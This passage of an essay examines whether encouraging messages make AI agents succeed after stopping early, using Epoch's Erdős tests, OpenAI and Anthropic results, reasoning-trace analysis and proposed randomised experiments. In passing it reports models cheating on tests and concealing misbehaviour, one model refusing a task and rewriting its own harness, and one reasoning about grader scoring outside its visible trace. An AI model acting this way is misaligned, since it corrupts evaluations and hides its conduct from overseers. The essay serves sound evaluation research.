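If a researcher writes a different message before each attempt, whichever message happens to come before the success will look like its cause.

People also tend to send encouragement only after a failure, which makes it look more effective than it is. If 100 agents that have just failed at this problem each try again after an encouraging message, about 20 will succeed. The group's success rate rises from 0% to 20%, but it would have risen by the same amount after any message that restarted the agents.

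If 20% is an average over different problems, the 67% figure is the most that luck could produce. An agent might always solve 20 problems out of 100 and never solve the other 80. Five attempts at each would then still solve only 20. Repeated attempts help on problems the agent solves some of the time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* contains an example from an older model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, but together they solved eight, so two of the second run's successes were on problems that the first run had failed. If Epoch had added some encouragement before the second run, it would have seemed to unlock two new problems, even though the total hadn't changed. (One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch's harness, so chance may not be the only difference between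 them.)

### Sixty-eight open problems with the failures included

In September 2026, Epoch published a test that fixed most of these rival causes in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who had assessed the cycle double cover proof and who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human guidance.

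A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every failed attempt ran out of budget. The failures were therefore not early stops. Both successes came without a person telling the agent to continue. Instead, the harness kept the agent going until it had a verified answer or hit a limit.

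Epoch then tried the same problems again with Astra, less systematically, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
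| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra failed twice on No. 548 and solved it once, without any encouraging message from Epoch. Either luck or the larger budgets could explain this pattern. All four successes on Nos. 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the $300 allowed in the main test. If the two failures came first, an encouraging message sent before the third attempt would have seemed to cause the success.

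The table also shows how the luck argument can fail. Attempts on Nos. 74 and 126 always succeeded, and the 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures never did, so for most of these problems, trying again did not change the result. If an agent had failed many times on a problem like one of the 56, a success right after a new message would be harder to attribute to chance.

No. 1, the oldest of the five, shows how much the budget matters. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which are all below 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this during the main test, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result because it cost $405.

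The attempt could exceed $300 because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Epoch's harness calculated spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model told the true figure might have behaved differently. Although nobody changed the wording on purpose, the misleading figure may have affected how long the agent tried.

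Two of the five answers, on Nos. 1 and 74, were disproofs. Astra might have missed both if Epoch had told it to assume that each conjecture was true, as OpenAI did in its cycle double cover prompt.

Failing to solve a problem within a budget doesn't show that the problem is beyond AI either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, and that many of the new solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month.

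### Why the number of failures matters

Suppose 100 teams each encourage an agent to solve a problem that it has a 3% chance of solving, regardless of how they prompt it. About three teams will succeed and publish, and they will all report encouraging the agent because all 100 teams did. A reader who sees only those papers will find encouragement in every success, but can't compare these successes with the roughly 97 failures or with attempts made without encouragement.

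Readers of OpenAI's August 2026 results are in roughly this position. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, noted that it leaves out the number of failures. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* added that it also leaves out the costs of failed attempts.

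Even the cost of the successes is unclear. OpenAI gives a total of under $2,000 for "these problems", which could mean all ten together, though Willison understood it to mean each problem. Either way, the figure doesn't include problems that the model failed to solve.

The cheapest solution to No. 74 cost $47, but across all its attempts Epoch spent over $220,000 and solved five conjectures, or more than $44,000 each. In the main test, it spent about $10,000 per conjecture solved.

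The choice of problem may also explain more of the August results than anything about the prompt. Zvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved the existence of non-sofic groups, one of the ten results, in their ordinary chat interfaces. If the report is right, older models could solve at least one of these problems once people knew to ask about it. Someone who tried such a problem for the first time and got a proof might have credited the wording of the prompt.

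In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answered one of those problems, the success rate would be about 9%. This estimate is rough because a family can contain several results, some results are partial, and OpenAI says that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

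Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts for these results, although its own advisory group had recommended publishing them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Without the prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they contained instructions to persist or whether such instructions helped.

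Anthropic's cryptography results have the same gap, since the company doesn't say how many algorithms Mythos examined in total. It does include weaker results, which is useful. Besides the attacks on AES and HAWK, it mentions practical attacks on reduced versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and gains of less than tenfold against three more algorithms.

### What outsiders can see of the reasoning

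A model's reasoning might show what caused a success when the published outcomes can't. Anthropic's account of Mythos's "chain of thought" (another name for a reasoning trace) covers only the session in which the idea for the Möbius Bridge arose, not the many later sessions that refined and checked it. By the time of that session, Mythos had refused the task, received the researcher's messages and rewritten the harness. The account therefore can't show why Mythos refused or why it changed course, and those events matter most for judging the encouragement's effect.

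The session begins with the written brief for the "inventor", which contains some encouragement of its own. According to the brief, the first differential attack "didn't beat anything — it invented the game", and the agent should do the same. In Anthropic's edited account, the agent calls this instruction "worth taking seriously". So the encouragement reached the agent, but an agent could easily write that about an instruction that made no difference to its work.

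According to the account, the agent also had twelve results left by earlier agents, seven of which concerned seven-round AES, although the brief was about six rounds. One of the seven compared 16 variants of the method behind the 2013 attack, which Mythos eventually improved. Another file listed that attack as the seven-round record and described anything faster as notable. These notes might have contributed more than the encouragement did, but their effects can't be separated from a single session.

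*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, an outside commentary, doubts that the document reveals much even about the harness. It notes that the session refers to many earlier agents but doesn't show several agents working at once.

For the cycle double cover proof, outsiders have the prompt, the finished proof and a reported running time of just under an hour. None of these shows what the individual agents attempted, or whether any of them tried to stop.

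### Raw traces, summaries and later explanations

Companies use words such as "reasoning" and "thinking process" for quite different records. A raw trace is the text that the model generated while it worked. A summary is a shorter version of that text, which usually leaves out most of the failed steps. A later explanation is a new text in which the model describes what it did, with or without access to the original trace. In an invented example, an agent is stuck on a proof and changes its approach:

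| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Doesn't cancel. Third time. They want something publishable. Try the other basis." |
| Summary | "Testing alternative approaches to the cancellation problem" |
| Later explanation | "I realised that the other basis was the natural choice." |

The summary leaves out the mention of what the user wants, and that mention might be an effect of an encouraging message. The later explanation presents a guess made after three failures as an insight. Both can mislead a reader about the cause even if everything they say about the mathematics is true.

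The AES document is closest to an explanation written afterward, because Mythos itself rewrote the transcript. People edited only the abstract. For the ten August results, OpenAI released what it calls a "narration" of the model's thinking. Willison describes this as a reconstruction that the model wrote from unpublished reasoning traces. The October release included abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families.

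Epoch links to transcripts for some of its own solutions and describes them as the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. These are the most useful public records of this kind because readers can compare what an agent wrote with what it did next. But when a developer hides a model's raw reasoning, the transcript can include only the reasoning that the developer makes available.

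A few outsiders get access to raw traces. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to those of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR found that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. It was reassured that OpenAI could detect this, partly because the company avoids training its models on what their traces contain. If training penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might keep the intentions but learn to leave them out of the trace.

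Something like this may have affected Mythos itself. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, in roughly 8% of Anthropic's reinforcement learning cases, the program that graded the model accidentally had access to its reasoning. It also reports that Anthropic found cases in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how an evaluator would score its work without any of this appearing in the visible trace. This commentary is second-hand, and it says Anthropic is unsure how large an effect the grading error had. Still, it is a reason to be careful with any explanation Mythos gives for stopping or continuing, even in an unedited trace.

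### Testing whether the trace explains the answer

Even a complete and honest-looking trace might not contain what determined the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by cutting off the trace after each sentence, forcing the model to answer immediately, and recording how the answer changed as more of the trace became available.

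Suppose a model writes six sentences about a multiple-choice question. If it is made to answer before writing anything, it picks B. If it is made to answer again after each sentence, it picks B, C, B, D, D and D in turn. The switch to C is probably noise, and the answer settles on D after the fourth sentence. The last two sentences do not change the answer, even if they read like the reasons for it.

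Datta and colleagues ran this test on three open Qwen3 models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, web search queries and choices between tools. With the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping it once the answer seemed stable saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by only 2%.

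These results show that much of a trace can come after the answer is already fixed, but the later text can still be useful as a check. If someone guesses the answer to a sum and then works it out, the check is worth doing even if the guess was right. The models lost a little accuracy when they stopped early, which suggests that some of their later reasoning served as a check.

The models and tasks are also very different from those in research. A model can't guess a two-page proof the way it can guess one of four options without any reasoning. In research, the reasoning often produces the answer instead of just leading to it, so a trace may be better evidence of how a model reached a proof than of how it chose a multiple-choice answer.

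The finding on choosing tools is more relevant to early stopping, because an agent that ends its own run makes a similar choice between submitting its work and calling another tool. In the tool tests, the models almost never changed their choice while reasoning. If the decision to submit is also fixed before the agent reasons about it, its stated reason, such as "this problem is too hard", may be a justification written afterwards. Datta and colleagues didn't test decisions to stop, but researchers could use their method to do so by cutting off the trace at several points before an agent stopped and forcing it to choose between submitting and continuing.

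Other experiments give reason to doubt that the text explains the behaviour. The extra reasoning after an added "Wait" usually changed a model's answer very little. Training by Igbinedion and colleagues removed much of the worried language from a model's trace but hardly improved its results, so most of its failures probably had another cause.

A trace can still show that an agent never read a message, had found the key idea before the message arrived, or cheated. It can also suggest a cause for researchers to test, but it can't establish that cause on its own, because a model could write the same sentence whether or not the thing it mentions affected its behavior.

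### A test that doesn't need the trace

Researchers can find out whether a message works, without knowing why, by randomly assigning different messages to otherwise identical agents and counting the successes. Højmark and colleagues used a similar approach when they changed what models believed about graders and measured what the models did. Fulcrum's controlled comparison also showed, without relying on the agent's explanation, that its prompt raised scores, although the prompt mixed encouragement with information.

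A test of early stopping should start every run from the same saved state. When an agent stops, the harness saves its files and history, and the researchers make many copies. Each copy gets one of several messages and either a small or a large extra budget. The control message should be a neutral "continue" instead of silence, because an agent that receives no reply stays stopped, and any message would outperform silence simply by restarting the loop.

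Crossing the messages with the budgets separates causes that look the same in a single case. These are three invented sets of success rates:

| What matters | "Continue", 1 hour | "Continue", 10 hours | Encouragement, 1 hour | Encouragement, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra time | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Only the wording | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Encouragement makes the agent use the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

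When people say that an agent gave up too soon, they usually mean the case in the last row. An agent that receives only "continue" soon stops again, so the larger budget doesn't help it. A comparison at a single budget could miss this.

A third message could add information, such as "a solution exists", to test whether information has more effect than encouragement. Another group of agents could start the task over without the earlier work, to show how much a new attempt achieves by itself. The harness and target should stay the same in every group. Researchers should publish all the runs and have someone judge the results without knowing which message each agent received.

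The judge also needs to look for cheating. METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats. An encouraging message might therefore raise the apparent success rate just by making the agent cheat more.

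### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time after "continue" and 40% after encouragement. Ten runs of each would give about two successes against four, a gap that could easily arise by chance, while 80 runs of each would give about 16 against 32, which chance alone would rarely produce.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To meet both conditions, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. The standard error here is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n, where n is the number of runs with each message. The test needs about 80 runs with each message, because the standard error is then about 0.07 and the expected difference of 0.20 is about 2.8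 times as large.

The AES project cost about $100,000. That covers the whole project, with its many agents and sessions, so one "run" in this sense means repeating all of it:

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per arm | Two arms at $100,000 a run | Two arms at $300 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 | $4 million | $12,000 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | $16 million | $48,000 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | $58 million | $174,000 |
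| 3% and 6% | 750 | $150 million | $450,000 |

Running each of the four combinations of message and budget 80 times would cost $32 million at AES prices. Starting the runs from a saved state might cost less, since the agents wouldn't have to repeat the earlier work. Even so, nobody is likely to run this test on AES just to find out whether a message helped.

The test would also be weak evidence about other problems if all the runs started from one saved state. An agent that stopped because its context was nearly full might respond quite differently from one that thought the problem was hopeless. A better test would use more states, with fewer copies of each, and compare the messages within each problem.

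Nos. 1, 548 and 571 of Epoch's Erdős problems would be suitable because Astra solved them some of the time, although three or four attempts give only a very rough idea of its success rate. It always solved Nos. 74 and 126, so a message couldn't improve on that, and the 56 conjectures it never solved are probably too hard. With a limit of $600 a run, 160 runs would cost at most $96,000, slightly less than the AES attack cost. The agents would need a harness that lets them stop, because Epoch's kept them working. They should also work offline and use a model trained before anyone had published the solutions.

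A much smaller test could check the best-supported claim in the AES case, that the researcher's message got Mythos working again. Anthropic could restore the agent to the point where it refused, send "continue" to half the copies and the researcher's message to the other half, and count how many in each group start new experiments. If 10% did so after "continue" and 60% after the message, about 15 runs per group would probably be enough to show the difference. Each run could end within minutes, once it was clear whether the agent had started work.
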